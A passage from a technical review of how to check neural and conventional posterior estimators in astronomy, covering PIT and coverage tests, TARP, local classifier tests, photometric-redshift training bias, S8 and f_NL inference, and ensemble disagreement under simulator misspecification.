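P(PIT ≤ u) = P(F(z₀) ≤ u) = P(z₀ ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u,

and this is the definition of a uniform distribution. Coverage tests have the same blind spot. A region that holds 95% of p(z) is the same region for every galaxy, and 95% of the galaxies lie in it.

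The real programs did worse because they made mistakes in extracting information from the brightness values, which trainZ does not use.

*Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms* (Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that an estimator has uniform PIT values if it returns the correct distribution given some function g(x) of the data x, so that q(z | x) = p(z | g(x)). Among galaxies that share a value of g(x), the true redshifts are draws from the distribution that the estimator returns, so their PIT values are uniform by the argument above. They remain uniform when these groups are pooled. trainZ is the special case in which g discards all the information in x. A network that used only two of the six filters could also pass the quantile tests.

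This matters beyond astronomy, because many networks for simulation-based inference first compress the data into a few summary numbers. If the compression loses information, the network can still be perfectly calibrated even though its posteriors are wider than necessary and centred in the wrong place for particular observations.

### The conditional density loss

Schmidt and colleagues found one measure of the full distributions that ranked trainZ last. The conditional density loss is the squared difference between the estimated and the true distribution, averaged over galaxies:

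L = E[ ∫ (q(z | x) − p(z | x))² dz ].

The true distribution p(z | x) is unknown, but multiplying out the square shows that one hardly needs it:

L = E[ ∫ q(z | x)² dz ] − 2 E[ q(z₀ | x) ] + K.

The first term depends only on the estimates. The second depends only on their density at the true redshift z₀, since averaging q over the true distribution is the same as averaging it over galaxies with known redshifts. K, the average of ∫ p(z | x)² dz, is unknown but the same for every program, so the published scores leave it out.

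A toy population shows how this loss differs from a PIT test. Half of the galaxies are red, with redshifts uniform between 0 and 1, and half are blue, with redshifts uniform between 1 and 2. An estimator that ignores colour returns a density of 1/2 from 0 to 2 for every galaxy. The correct estimator returns a density of 1 over the half of the range that matches the galaxy's colour. Both produce uniform PIT values, but their losses differ. For the first, the integral of the squared density is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 and the density at the true redshift is always 0.5, so the loss is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5. For the correct estimator, the loss is 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. Adding K, which is 1 here, gives full squared differences of 0.5 and 0.

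The table gives the results for trainZ and seven of the real programs.

| Program | Method | Share of extreme PIT values (ideal 0.0002) | Conditional density loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| trainZ | Same distribution for every galaxy | 0.0002 | −0.83 |
| LePhare | Template spectra | 0.0486 | −1.66 |
| METAPhoR | Neural network | 0.0229 | −6.28 |
| ANNz2 | Neural networks | 0.0265 | −6.88 |
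| SkyNet | Neural network | 0.0001 | −7.89 |
| GPz | Gaussian process | 0.0058 | −9.93 |
| CMNN | Training galaxies of similar colour | 0.0034 | −10.43 |
| FlexZBoost | Boosted decision trees | 0.0202 | −10.60 |

A correct Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ has a loss of −0.28/σ. If every galaxy had the same σ, a loss of −10.60 would correspond to a σ of 0.027, and a loss of −0.83 to a σ of 0.34.

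The ranking needs some care because FlexZBoost chose its settings by minimising this kind of loss, which gave it an advantage on this measure. ANNz2, one of the two best real programs on the PIT measures, had a similar advantage there because its training used PIT values. Since K is unknown, the loss can only rank the programs, as is also true of the training loss.

The loss also penalizes outliers only lightly. About 8,000 of FlexZBoost's test galaxies had extreme PIT values, where a calibrated program would have had about 80. In many of these cases, the program put no probability where the true redshift lies. A single such galaxy would make the average log density minus infinity, but it simply adds nothing to the second term of the conditional density loss. A program can therefore have the best loss and still rule out the true redshift far too often.

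### Testing coverage for one kind of galaxy

The loss is a single number for the whole test set, so it does not show which galaxies have bad estimates. Zhao and colleagues start from a second theorem: for a single quantity such as redshift, the estimate at a given x is correct if and only if the PIT values of galaxies with exactly that x are uniform. In the toy population, the colour-blind estimator gives every red galaxy a PIT value below 0.5 and every blue galaxy one above it, so checking the PIT values of either colour alone would expose the fault.

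Because x consists of six measured brightness values, no two galaxies have exactly the same x. The local coverage test of Zhao and colleagues therefore uses regression to borrow information from similar galaxies.

1. Compute the PIT value of every test galaxy.
2. Choose a level α, such as 0.25, and label each galaxy 1 if its PIT value is below α and 0 if not.
3. Train a regression to predict the label from x. Its output r(x) estimates the probability that a galaxy like x has a PIT value below α, which should equal α.
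4. Repeat this for a grid of levels, and average the squared differences between r(x) and α. This gives a test statistic T(x) for any x of interest.
5. Replace the PIT values with random numbers between 0 and 1, retrain the regressions and recompute T(x). Do this many times. The share of these values that exceed the original T(x) is the p-value.

For a red galaxy in the toy population, r(x) is 0.5 at α = 0.25 and 1 at α = 0.5. Plotting r(x) against α gives a local P-P plot, whose shape shows how the estimate is wrong. The curve for red galaxies runs above the diagonal because their estimated redshifts are too high, and the curve for blue galaxies runs below it. The average of the two curves is exactly the diagonal. An S-shaped curve indicates a distribution of the wrong width.

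Testing 200 locations at the 5% level produces about ten false alarms. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend starting with one global test, which averages T(x) over all test points, and then correcting the local p-values for the number of locations tested.

In their first experiment, the quantity to be predicted is normally distributed around x₁ + x₂ with a standard deviation of 1, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8. They trained one model on both inputs and another on x₁ alone. Both passed the ordinary PIT test on 200 test points. The global version of the new test rejected the x₁-only model (p = 0.004) but not the model trained on both inputs (p = 0.894). The x₁-only model's predictions are too high by 0.8x₁ − x₂ on average, which is 1.8 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The local P-P plots show errors of this kind where they occur.

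In another experiment, closer to scientific use, they simulated small images of galaxies, 90% of them nearly round and 10% elongated, and trained neural networks to output the posterior of the galaxy's rotation angle. They selected the network with the lowest average loss on separate test images, but it still failed the global test (p < 0.001). The local tests showed that the failure came from the elongated galaxies, for which the posteriors were severely biased. The fit was generally good for the nearly round ones.

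The method is only as sensitive as its regression. If the regression does not distinguish red galaxies from blue ones, r(x) equals α everywhere and the colour-blind estimator passes again. Zhao and colleagues advise choosing the regression with the smallest error on validation data.

### A classifier test for a single observation

With several parameters, one can rank by estimated density, but Zhao and colleagues point out that these ranks can be uniform at a given x even when the posterior there is wrong. Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023) offer a test that handles several parameters together, the local classifier two-sample test (*L-C2ST*).

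The classifier score that Hermans and colleagues criticised needs samples from the true posterior, so it works only on problems where that posterior is known. Linhart and colleagues avoid this by training on many observations at once. They simulate new pairs of parameters and data, (θ, x), and for each x they also draw one sample from the estimated posterior. The classifier receives x along with either the true parameter or the sample, and has to tell which it is. With unlimited data, the best possible classifier outputs the probability

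d(θ, x) = p(θ | x) / [p(θ | x) + q(θ | x)]

that the parameter is the true one. If the estimated posterior at x is correct, d is 1/2 for every θ. To test one particular observation, one draws many samples from the estimated posterior there, feeds them to the classifier and averages (d − 1/2)². No samples from the true posterior are necessary.

For a red galaxy and the colour-blind estimator, d is 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 at redshifts below 1 and 0 above. Half of the samples fall in each range, so the statistic is 0.5 × (1/6)² + 0.5 × (1/2)² = 0.14. A correct estimator would ideally have 0, but in practice chance keeps the statistic above that. To find out by how much, the user shuffles the labels, retrains the classifier and recomputes the statistic, typically about 100 times. All of these classifiers also take x as an input, so the user can test further observations without retraining.

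sbi's *Local Classifier Two-Sample Tests (L-C2ST)*, a tutorial for a software package, suggests reserving about 10% of the simulations for the test. Its example trains a posterior network for the two coordinates of a point on only 1,000 simulations and stops the training early. The test rejects the posterior at all three observations tried. Colouring the posterior samples by the classifier's output shows too little probability in the centre and too much around it, so the posteriors are too wide. The tutorial calls the outer areas "over-confident", meaning only that they hold too much probability, which readers could easily mistake for the opposite diagnosis.

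Linhart and colleagues applied the test to a model of brain signals with four unknown parameters. They trained a normalizing flow on 50,000 simulations and used 10,000 more for testing. Rank tests of the individual parameters found nothing wrong. The expected coverage test found a deviation but could not locate it. The local test, run on nine observations that differed in one parameter, showed that the posteriors were worst when this parameter was near either end of its prior range. For one of the observations, the flow overestimated two parameters and underestimated a third.

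Passing the test does not guarantee a correct posterior, although the sbi tutorial suggests that it can. The theorem behind the test assumes the best possible classifier, and a weak classifier outputs values near 1/2 whether or not the posterior is right. On one benchmark problem with five parameters, Linhart and colleagues compared their statistic with one computed from true posterior samples. As they enlarged the network's training set, their statistic fell much faster than the other, which made the remaining errors look smaller than they were. They advise checking the classifier itself, for instance by cross-validation.

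### When the training galaxies are unrepresentative

trainZ passed the PIT tests because its training galaxies had the same redshift distribution as the test galaxies. Real training sets do not, because spectra are easier to obtain for bright galaxies, which tend to be closer. Suppose 80% of the training galaxies in the toy population are red, although only half of all galaxies are. The colour-blind estimator then puts 80% of its probability below redshift 1. Every blue galaxy gets a PIT value above 0.8, so half of all PIT values lie there instead of a fifth.

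Crafford, Malz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Effects of Spectroscopic Training Set Imperfection on Photometric Redshift Performance*, carried out a realistic version of this experiment. They drew simulated galaxies from a normalizing flow, so they could compute each one's true redshift distribution, which Schmidt and colleagues could not do. They filtered the training galaxies to imitate six existing sets of spectra, and tested trainZ and four real programs on about 31,000 unfiltered galaxies. With biased training sets, trainZ's PIT values shifted markedly upwards, and it no longer passed.

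The real programs' results depended more on which galaxies the training set covered than on how many it contained. The training set that imitated zCOSMOS, a survey of fairly bright galaxies, had 32,089 galaxies but none beyond a redshift of about 1.5. The one that imitated the mixed set of spectra used by the Hyper Suprime-Cam survey had only 14,253, but they covered nearly the whole redshift range. GPz did much worse with the larger set.

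A common way of counting outliers did not detect this failure. Crafford and colleagues took the most probable redshift for each galaxy and counted errors of more than three standard deviations. GPz had an outlier rate of 0.0% with the zCOSMOS set and 19.75% with a representative one. Its errors with the zCOSMOS set were so widely scattered that none exceeded the three-standard-deviation threshold.

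The programs also differed in whether users could detect the problem from the output. PZFlow, which uses a normalizing flow, returned no estimate for 82% of the test galaxies when trained on the zCOSMOS set, and for 98% when trained on a set of still brighter galaxies. GPz often returned extremely wide distributions for unfamiliar galaxies, which a user could filter out. CMNN usually returned distributions that showed no sign of the problem.

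Crafford and colleagues could detect these failures because their test galaxies were representative. When a survey instead sets aside some of its own spectra for testing, the test galaxies have the same bias as the training galaxies. In the toy population, if 80% of the test galaxies are red, as in the training set, the colour-blind estimator's PIT values are uniform again. The local tests have the same weakness, because their regressions and classifiers are trained on the same biased sample and can't learn anything about regions where it contains no galaxies.

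### From redshift errors to cosmology

Much of cosmology needs the redshift distribution of a large group of galaxies more than the redshift of each one. In weak lensing, the gravity of matter along the line of sight slightly distorts the images of the galaxies behind it. Cosmologists sort these galaxies into a few redshift bins and infer from the distortions how strongly matter clumps. They usually report the result as

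S₈ = σ₈ √(Ωₘ / 0.3),

where σ₈ is the strength of the clumping and Ωₘ the density of matter. Light from a more distant galaxy passes more matter on its way and suffers more distortion. If the analysis places the galaxies too far away, less clumping is enough to explain the distortion, and S₈ comes out too low.

*Status of the S8 Tension* (2026), a review of the disagreement between different measurements of S₈, gives a rule of thumb that an error in a bin's mean redshift changes S₈ by about −0.4 × S₈ × the error × the bin's weight in the result. If S₈ is 0.8 and the mean redshifts of all bins are 0.05 too high, S₈ comes out about 0.016 too low. Recent surveys report S₈ with an uncertainty of about 0.02, so this error would be about 80% as large as the uncertainty.

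The simplest way to estimate the redshift distribution of a group of galaxies is to add up the distributions of its members. Schmidt and colleagues did this for their whole test set and compared the results with the Rubin collaboration's ten-year targets for the mean and variance. Even with perfect training data, only ANNz2, CMNN and trainZ met both targets. TrainZ makes some sense for this purpose, and lensing surveys have used closely related methods that give each galaxy the redshift distribution of training galaxies with similar brightness and colour. These methods still need a representative training set or a correction for an unrepresentative one.

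The choice of program can affect the cosmological result. *First Constraints from Marked Angular Power Spectra* (2025), an analysis of first-year data from the Hyper Suprime-Cam survey, tested this with simulations based on the redshifts of two alternative programs. One raised S₈ by 0.2 standard errors, while the other lowered it by up to 0.85 standard errors, an amount that varied unpredictably with the angular scales included.

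S₈ has also changed in real surveys, but it is unclear how much of the change is due to redshifts. The Kilo-Degree Survey's value rose from about 0.76 in its fourth data release to about 0.82 in its final one, and the 2026 review attributes this primarily to better redshift distributions. The survey's own final analysis, *KiDS-Legacy* (2025), supports a weaker claim. Repeating the earlier analysis with new redshift bins and a much larger set of spectra only slightly reduced its disagreement with the Planck satellite's measurements of the early universe, to 1.12 standard errors in S₈.

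Two later checks used spectra from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which has measured the redshifts of millions of galaxies. *A Unified Photometric Redshift Calibration for Weak Lensing Surveys* (2025) derived different redshift distributions for the earlier data but found no significant change in the cosmological results. *Direct Photometric Redshift Calibration of Weak Lensing Surveys* (2026) found additional distant galaxies in several bins of the final data, yet S₈ moved only from 0.815 to 0.808. In some bins the rest of the distribution had shifted toward lower redshift, which left the mean redshift about the same.

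An analysis can also estimate the redshift errors from the lensing data itself. *Cosmic Shear constraints from HSC Year 3 with clustering calibration* (2025) checked such estimates for the two most distant bins of the Hyper Suprime-Cam survey. The lensing data had implied considerably larger redshift errors than calibration with DESI's galaxies and quasars did. The DESI calibration gave an S₈ of 0.804, with an uncertainty of about 0.019.

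Allowing for redshift errors makes the cosmological results less precise. Bertmann, Porredon and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid preparation. Impact of redshift distribution uncertainties*, calculated how much precision is lost for the first data release of the Euclid space telescope. They measured precision by the inverse of the area of the confidence region for two numbers that describe dark energy and how it changes over time. If the mean and width of the redshift distributions of the foreground galaxies are uncertain by 0.1% of (1 + z), 96% of the precision remains, falling to 80% at 0.4% and 73% at 0.8%. These figures assume well-behaved distributions that can only shift or stretch, and leave out outliers.

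## Cosmic initial conditions: passing the coverage tests and still differing from a second method

An estimator can use its data, pass the standard tests and still give unreliable error bars. Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026) found this in cosmology, in *Coverage is not enough*. Their neural estimator passed the rank test and a newer coverage test, but its error bars differed from those of a conventional analysis of the same simulated universes. It also often gave less precise answers when given more data.

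The quantity they infer, f_NL, describes the starting conditions of the universe. Galaxies grew from slight unevenness in the early distribution of matter. The simplest theories of inflation, the burst of expansion that is thought to have produced this unevenness, predict that it follows a bell curve almost exactly. f_NL measures one kind of departure from the bell curve. Cosmologists write the early gravitational potential as

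Φ = φ + f_NL (φ² − ⟨φ²⟩),

where φ follows a bell curve and ⟨φ²⟩ is the average of φ². The square is positive whether φ is positive or negative, so the extra term makes the distribution lopsided. φ is typically about 10⁻⁵, so even f_NL = 100 changes the potential by only about one part in a thousand. The Planck satellite measured −0.9 ± 5.1 from the oldest light in the universe, which is consistent with zero. A value clearly different from zero would be a major discovery, and an error bar that is too short could produce a false one.

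A nonzero f_NL also changes how halos, the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form, cluster on very large scales. Alokda and colleagues used simulated cubes of the universe, each nearly five billion light years across, and summarised the halos in each cube in three ways. The power spectrum (7 numbers) measures how strongly the halos cluster at each scale. The bispectrum (62 numbers) describes correlations among three waves at a time, and the wavelet scattering transform (41 numbers) captures further structure.

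The neural method was a ratio estimator whose classifier has to pick the matching parameter from among several candidates. They trained it on 800 simulations with f_NL between −300 and 300 and kept another 200 for validation. The conventional method assumes that the summary numbers x scatter around their mean m in a Gaussian way,

log p(x | f_NL) = −½ (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m) + constant.

They fitted m as a quadratic function of f_NL, and estimated the covariance matrix Σ from 800 simulations with f_NL = 0. Because f_NL was the only unknown, they could compute the posterior on a grid of 1,000 values. They applied both methods to the same 1,000 further simulations, all with f_NL = 0.

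### Distances to random points

*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the newer coverage test, Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP).

1. Draw true parameters θ₀ from the prior and simulate data x.
2. Draw samples from the estimated posterior for x.
3. Choose a reference point r in parameter space.
4. Compute the fraction of samples that lie closer to r than θ₀ does.
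5. Repeat for many simulations, and check that the fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the posterior is correct, the fractions are uniform for the same reason as the ranks in the rank test.

Rank tests usually check one parameter at a time, whereas TARP uses distances that involve all the parameters. TARP also needs only samples, so it works for diffusion models that do not supply a density. Lemos and colleagues applied it to the reconstruction of a galaxy image with 256 pixels, each an unknown parameter. An exact sampling method passed the test, which also revealed a subtle bias in an approximate method.

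They also constructed a fault that ordinary coverage tests miss. The true value determines how far the posterior's centre is displaced from it, and they chose the displacements so that, over all true values, they have the same distribution as ordinary random errors. The truth then falls inside the smallest 68% region 68% of the time, and the rank of each parameter is uniform. TARP detects the fault because posteriors with similar true values are all displaced in the same direction.

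Lemos and colleagues prove that an estimator is the true posterior if its coverage is correct for regions centred on reference points at every position. In the proof, they shrink the regions to tiny balls. If the estimated and true probabilities agree in every such ball, the two densities agree everywhere. But coverage has to be correct for every rule for choosing reference points, including rules that depend on the data.

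In the toy population of red and blue galaxies, the colour-blind estimator spreads its probability evenly over redshifts from 0 to 2. If the reference points are chosen without regard to colour, the fractions are uniform and the estimator passes. If the reference point is instead 0 for red galaxies and 2 for blue ones, the true redshift is never more than 1 away from it, so no fraction exceeds 0.5 and the estimator fails. Lemos and colleagues found the same with an estimator that always returned the prior. It passed when they drew the reference points at random and failed when they placed each one near the first data value.

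Alokda and colleagues drew their reference points from the prior, so their test could not detect a network that ignored part of the data. They also had only 200 simulations for it. At that sample size, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test they used to check the fractions rejects at the 5% level only if the largest gap between the observed curve and the diagonal reaches almost 10 percentage points. They had also chosen the network's training settings from 300 trials to make the ranks as uniform as possible, apparently on the same 200 simulations, so its good result on the rank test was partly due to this selection. A version tuned only on the training loss also passed both tests, which makes the result a little more convincing.

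TARP curves are also easy to misread. *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) takes a curve on the diagonal as a sign of a "well-calibrated and trustworthy posterior", and a curve below it as a sign of overconfidence. The second rule is correct when coverage is computed with the smallest credible region at each level. Random reference points, however, mostly lie outside the bulk of the posterior. If the posterior is too narrow, nearly all of its samples, or nearly none, tend to be closer to the reference point than the true value is. The curve therefore lies above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high ones.

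### Similar centres, different error bars

For the power spectrum, the two methods agreed closely on the best value of f_NL. The rank correlation between their posterior means was 0.97, where 1 means that both methods put the 1,000 universes in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The correlation was only 0.48 for the posterior widths and −0.18 for the kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails are. The neural posteriors mostly had sharper peaks and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the conventional ones slightly lighter tails.

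The figure of 0.48 makes the disagreement look larger than it is. When the likelihood is Gaussian and the mean depends almost linearly on f_NL, the posterior has nearly the same width for every universe, so small differences can change how the universes rank by width. The two methods' widths generally differed by less than 25%, and their averages were similar. But an astronomer has only one universe to analyse, and the neural method's error bar for it depended more on chance than the other method's did.

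In most universes, the neural method gave a wider posterior from the power spectrum and bispectrum together than from one of them alone, although adding data should usually narrow a posterior. The joint posterior was at least as narrow as both separate ones in only 6.7% of the universes, or 19.8% for the version tuned on the training loss, compared with 84.3% for the conventional method.

Adding data can legitimately widen a posterior if the two parts of a particular data set conflict, even though information theory shows that more data cannot reduce the information gained on average over the prior. Such conflicts cannot easily explain a failure in more than 90% of cases. A referee suggested that the neural method might instead give unusually narrow posteriors for the separate statistics by using features that a Gaussian likelihood ignores. To test this, Alokda and colleagues compared the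 combined neural posteriors with the conventional posteriors for the separate statistics, and found that the substitution made too little difference to explain the result.

### Coverage at one true value

The rank test and TARP draw a new true value from the prior for every test case. But the real universe has a single value of f_NL. Delaunoy writes expected coverage in a form that separates the two ideas:

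expected coverage = ∫ C(θ) p(θ) dθ,

where C(θ) is the coverage at a fixed true value, meaning the share of data sets simulated at θ whose credible region contains θ. The integral can be correct even if C(θ) is wrong almost everywhere.

Suppose a network's 68% intervals contain the truth 58% of the time when f_NL is between −150 and 150, and 78% of the time when it is further from zero. Under a flat prior from −300 to 300, average coverage is exactly 68%. If the posteriors are Gaussian and correctly centred, the error bars are about 19% too short in the inner region and 23% too long in the outer one. These errors do not quite cancel at the 95% level, where average coverage is 93.6%. A test with 200 cases would usually miss this shortfall, even though the error bars are too short whenever the true f_NL is near zero.

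Errors can also cancel between parameters. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) builds a ratio estimator for a family of time-series models from separate pieces, one per parameter. Overconfidence in one piece can offset underconfidence in another and leave the overall coverage correct. The paper proposes checking each piece separately, using the distribution of each parameter given the data and the parameters before it.

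Alokda and colleagues measured coverage at f_NL = 0:

| Data | Conventional, 68% level | Conventional, 95% level | Neural, 68% level | Neural, 95% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum | 71% | 97% | 58% | 93% |
| Bispectrum | 72% | 99% | 60% | 95% |
| Power spectrum and bispectrum | 71% | 97% | 62% | 96% |
| Wavelet scattering transform | 70% | 97% | 59% | 91% |
| All three | 73% | 98% | 60% | 91% |

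With 1,000 universes the standard error at the 68% level is 1.5 points, so chance does not explain a coverage of 58%.

But even an exact posterior can miss the stated level at a fixed true value, so physicists who need the stated coverage at every true value construct their intervals differently. Suppose θ has a standard normal prior and the data are θ plus standard normal noise. The exact 68% interval then contains the truth 84% of the time if θ = 0, but only 28% of the time if θ = 2, because the prior pulls the estimates towards zero. Alokda and colleagues therefore use coverage at a fixed true value only to compare the two methods. Both methods had the same flat prior and data, so their coverage should have been nearly the same if both posteriors were accurate.

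It is unclear how the neural estimator passed the averaged tests. It may be underconfident at other values of f_NL, as in the example above, or its average coverage may also be several points too low, which 200 simulations could easily fail to show. Measuring coverage at a few other true values would help decide between these explanations.

### Which method is wrong

When two methods disagree, at least one is inaccurate, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The conventional method assumes that the summary numbers have a Gaussian distribution. Alokda and colleagues applied six tests of this assumption, and only the power spectrum passed all six. The bispectrum passed one, both alone and combined with the power spectrum. In those two cases, the neural method might differ from the conventional one because it has learned the true, non-Gaussian distribution.

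The conventional method also had an advantage in this comparison because its covariance matrix came from simulations with f_NL = 0, the value in all the test universes. The neural network, by contrast, was trained on 800 simulations with f_NL values spread between −300 and 300. The comparison is therefore little evidence of which method would do better if f_NL were 200.

Some of the evidence against the neural method comes from comparing networks with each other rather than with the conventional method. Alokda and colleagues also trained a normalizing flow and a balanced ratio estimator on the power spectrum. Both passed the rank test and TARP, yet their posterior widths typically differed from the original network's by up to 10 to 25%. All three networks estimate the same posterior, so at most one can be right. Compared with the original network, the flow tended to be slightly overconfident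 and the balanced estimator mildly underconfident.

The neural posteriors widened when the bispectrum was added, which is also evidence of a fault in the network, regardless of the conventional method's results. The coverage figures suggest a different fault from the underconfidence that Alokda and colleagues describe. The neural intervals were wider than the conventional ones but contained the true value less often, 62% of the time compared with 71%, so their centres must have been further from the truth. This would happen if the network failed to extract some of the information in the 69 numbers. Like the colour-blind estimator, it could then still pass both averaged tests, because the reference points did not depend on the data.

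Computing the average log density that each method gives to the true f_NL, over new simulations with values drawn from the prior, could help settle which method is more accurate. As in the falling feather example, the method with the higher average is closer to the true posterior, so neither method has to serve as the reference.

### How many simulations are enough

Too few training simulations might explain the lost information. Bairagi, Wandelt and Villaescusa-Navarro (2025), in *How many simulations do we need for simulation-based inference in cosmology?*, studied how the number of simulations affects a network that estimates five cosmological parameters from a power spectrum of 128 numbers. The network gives a single estimate of each parameter, not a distribution, but many neural density estimators first compress their data with such a network. The paper compares the network's error with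 the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest variance that any unbiased estimate can have.

They started with a widely used set of 2,000 simulations, 1,500 of them for training, and found that it was too small even for this simple statistic. The gap between the network's loss and the bound shrank roughly as N^(−0.39), where N is the number of simulations. From this they predicted that about 4,000 simulations would be enough, then confirmed this with 32,768 new ones. Adding simulations often helped more than adding network layers.

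Alokda and colleagues had an easier problem, with one parameter and at most 110 numbers. They justified their 800 training simulations by showing that networks trained on 600 gave similar posteriors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two networks can agree while both are far from the best possible result. If the gap to that result shrinks as N^(−0.39), going from 600 to 800 simulations reduces it by only 11%, and halving it takes almost six times as many simulations. But the network that received all three statistics did better than the one that received two. Its posterior was at least as narrow as the narrowest of the separate posteriors in 48.0% of the universes, so having too few simulations for the length of the data cannot be the whole explanation.

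Homer, Friedrich and Gruen (2024), in *Simulation-based inference has its own Dodelson-Schneider effect*, tested whether coverage reveals such a shortage. They simulated 450 lensing measurements with Gaussian noise and three unknown parameters, a problem whose true posterior they could calculate. They repeated each analysis 200 times, with true values drawn from the prior.

The effect in the title comes from conventional analyses. If one estimates the covariance matrix of n numbers from N simulations, noise in the matrix makes the best estimates of k parameters scatter more, and their variance grows by a factor of about

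1 + (n − k)/(N − n).

With 450 numbers, three parameters and 600 simulations, this factor is about 4, which doubles the error bars. In the f_NL study, with 69 numbers and 800 simulations, it is only 1.09, so this effect hardly weakens the conventional method.

Homer and colleagues found that neural methods lose at least as much precision when they also have to learn from simulations how to compress the data. With a few hundred or a few thousand simulations the posteriors were much too wide, and they reached the correct width only at about 40,000. Yet coverage was correct, within the errors, for every number of simulations. Compressing the data with the known covariance matrix instead gave posteriors of the correct width throughout. The density estimator was therefore working properly, and the wide posteriors reflected the uncertainty left by poor compression.

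A coverage test thus cannot show that a network has had enough simulations to use all the information in its data. *Robust CMB B-mode analysis with Needlet-ILC and simulation-based inference* (2025), which looks for traces of early gravitational waves in the polarisation of the cosmic microwave background, relies on coverage tests to judge whether it has enough simulations as well as to judge accuracy. Its tests are otherwise careful, checking the parameters both jointly and individually because errors in different parameters can offset each other in a joint test. The paper also notes that reference points may depend on the data.

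Independent comparisons are rare in more complicated problems because they need so much computation. Conventional analyses of galaxy cluster catalogues become slower as the samples grow and as more nuisance parameters have to be averaged over. Zelmer, Bulbul and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Cluster Cosmology with Set-Based Neural Network Architectures*, trained their estimator on 200,000 simulated catalogues, which took about 11 hours on 1,152 processors. They validated it with the rank test and TARP. They report precision comparable to that of conventional analyses of larger samples, but similar precision on different samples does not show that two methods would give the same posterior for the same data.

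*Tracing the Cosmic Origins* used 10,000 simulations in total and tested coverage on 500 cases, but omitted an independent comparison because it would have taken too much computation. Its main result is that adding a reconstruction of the early density field to the data reduced the product of the error bars of four parameters by 56% in the median case without noise, or about 18% per parameter. That is about as large as the differences between the three neural methods that passed the same tests in the f_NL study. The same kind of network produced the posteriors with and without the reconstruction, so some of its errors may cancel in the comparison. But if the network extracted a smaller share of the available information from the original data than from the extended data, part of the improvement comes from the network, and a coverage test would not reveal this.

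## Ensembles that disagree when the data do not fit the simulator

Coverage tests cannot reveal a wrong simulator, because their test cases come from the simulator itself. Checking the simulator requires the real observation. One check is to train several networks, apply them all to that observation and see whether they agree.

A misspecified simulator causes two kinds of error. First, even an exact calculation gives the posterior of the wrong model. This error is interpretable for conventional methods because, as *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) explains, with enough data they converge to the parameter values that bring the wrong model closest to the true process in KL divergence. Second, a neural estimator may fail to compute the wrong model's posterior, because the observation is unlike anything in its training data.

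### Networks outside their training data

In *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*, Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022) were the first to benchmark this additional error. In their simplest problem, the unknown θ is the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The simulator draws 100 numbers from the curve and returns their average and standard deviation. To create a mismatch, they added noise to the observed numbers. With noise of standard deviation 2, the returned standard deviation rises to about 2.2, whereas in the training simulations it almost always lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

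The extra noise should not change the answer, because when the width of the curve is known, only the average carries information about θ. The model's exact posterior is therefore still a narrow bell curve around the observed average. But the networks' training data did not include a standard deviation of 2.2. The posterior, likelihood and ratio estimators all closely matched the exact posterior until the noise was added, and then all three were badly wrong. The posterior and likelihood estimators put their probability in ranges of θ that did not overlap with each other. Networks trained from other random starting points lost a similar amount of accuracy, but the error of any particular network was unpredictable.

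Cannon and colleagues then measured coverage on three problems, with 50 observations at each of five levels of mismatch. Individual networks generally became more overconfident and more erratic as the mismatch grew. Averaging the posteriors of several networks helped in most settings, but sometimes gave lower coverage than a typical single network. Approximate Bayesian computation still performed well on two of the problems. On the third, a model of market prices disturbed by a burst of volatility, no method did well at every level of mismatch.

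Later work has found the same weakness. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) compared a neural estimator with Markov chain Monte Carlo on a model of reaction times. The two agreed until the data included occasional slow responses caused by mind-wandering, which the simulator left out. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and Warne, 2026) still names extrapolation to unfamiliar data as a main cause of unreliable neural posteriors, and proposes giving more weight in training to simulations that resemble the observation.

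Newer networks still have this problem. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that its pretrained model also became less accurate as misspecification grew, especially when the prior was wrong. However, the paper measured accuracy against the posterior of the correct model, so an exact calculation with the wrong prior would have lost accuracy too.

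### The KL matrix

Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni use this erratic behaviour as a warning signal. They train several networks on the same task from different random starting weights. For the actual observation x, they then compute the KL divergence between each pair of posteriors:

Kᵢⱼ = KL(qᵢ ‖ qⱼ) ≈ (1/S) Σ [log qᵢ(θₛ | x) − log qⱼ(θₛ | x)], with S samples θₛ drawn from qᵢ.

This requires only samples and densities, which a normalizing flow produces quickly, and does not require the true posterior. For ratio estimators, Alvey and colleagues suggest using the learned ratios in place of the densities, because the prior cancels. This substitution assumes that each ratio times the prior integrates to one, which training does not ensure for data unlike the training set.

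To see what a given divergence means, take two bell curves of the same width σ whose centres are g standard deviations apart. The difference in log density at θ is

[(θ − μⱼ)² − (θ − μᵢ)²] / (2σ²).

For samples from qᵢ, the first square averages σ² + g²σ² and the second averages σ², so the divergence is g²/2. A divergence of 0.07 therefore means a shift of √0.14, or about 0.37 standard deviations. A difference in width can produce the same value, for example if the centres coincide and qⱼ is about a third wider than qᵢ.

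The true posterior is unique, so two networks that disagree cannot both be right. If their centres are 0.37 standard deviations apart, at least one is off by 0.19 or more. The largest entry in the matrix therefore gives a lower bound on the worst network's error. Divergences add up over parameters, so Alvey and colleagues recommend dividing by the number of parameters before judging whether a value is small.

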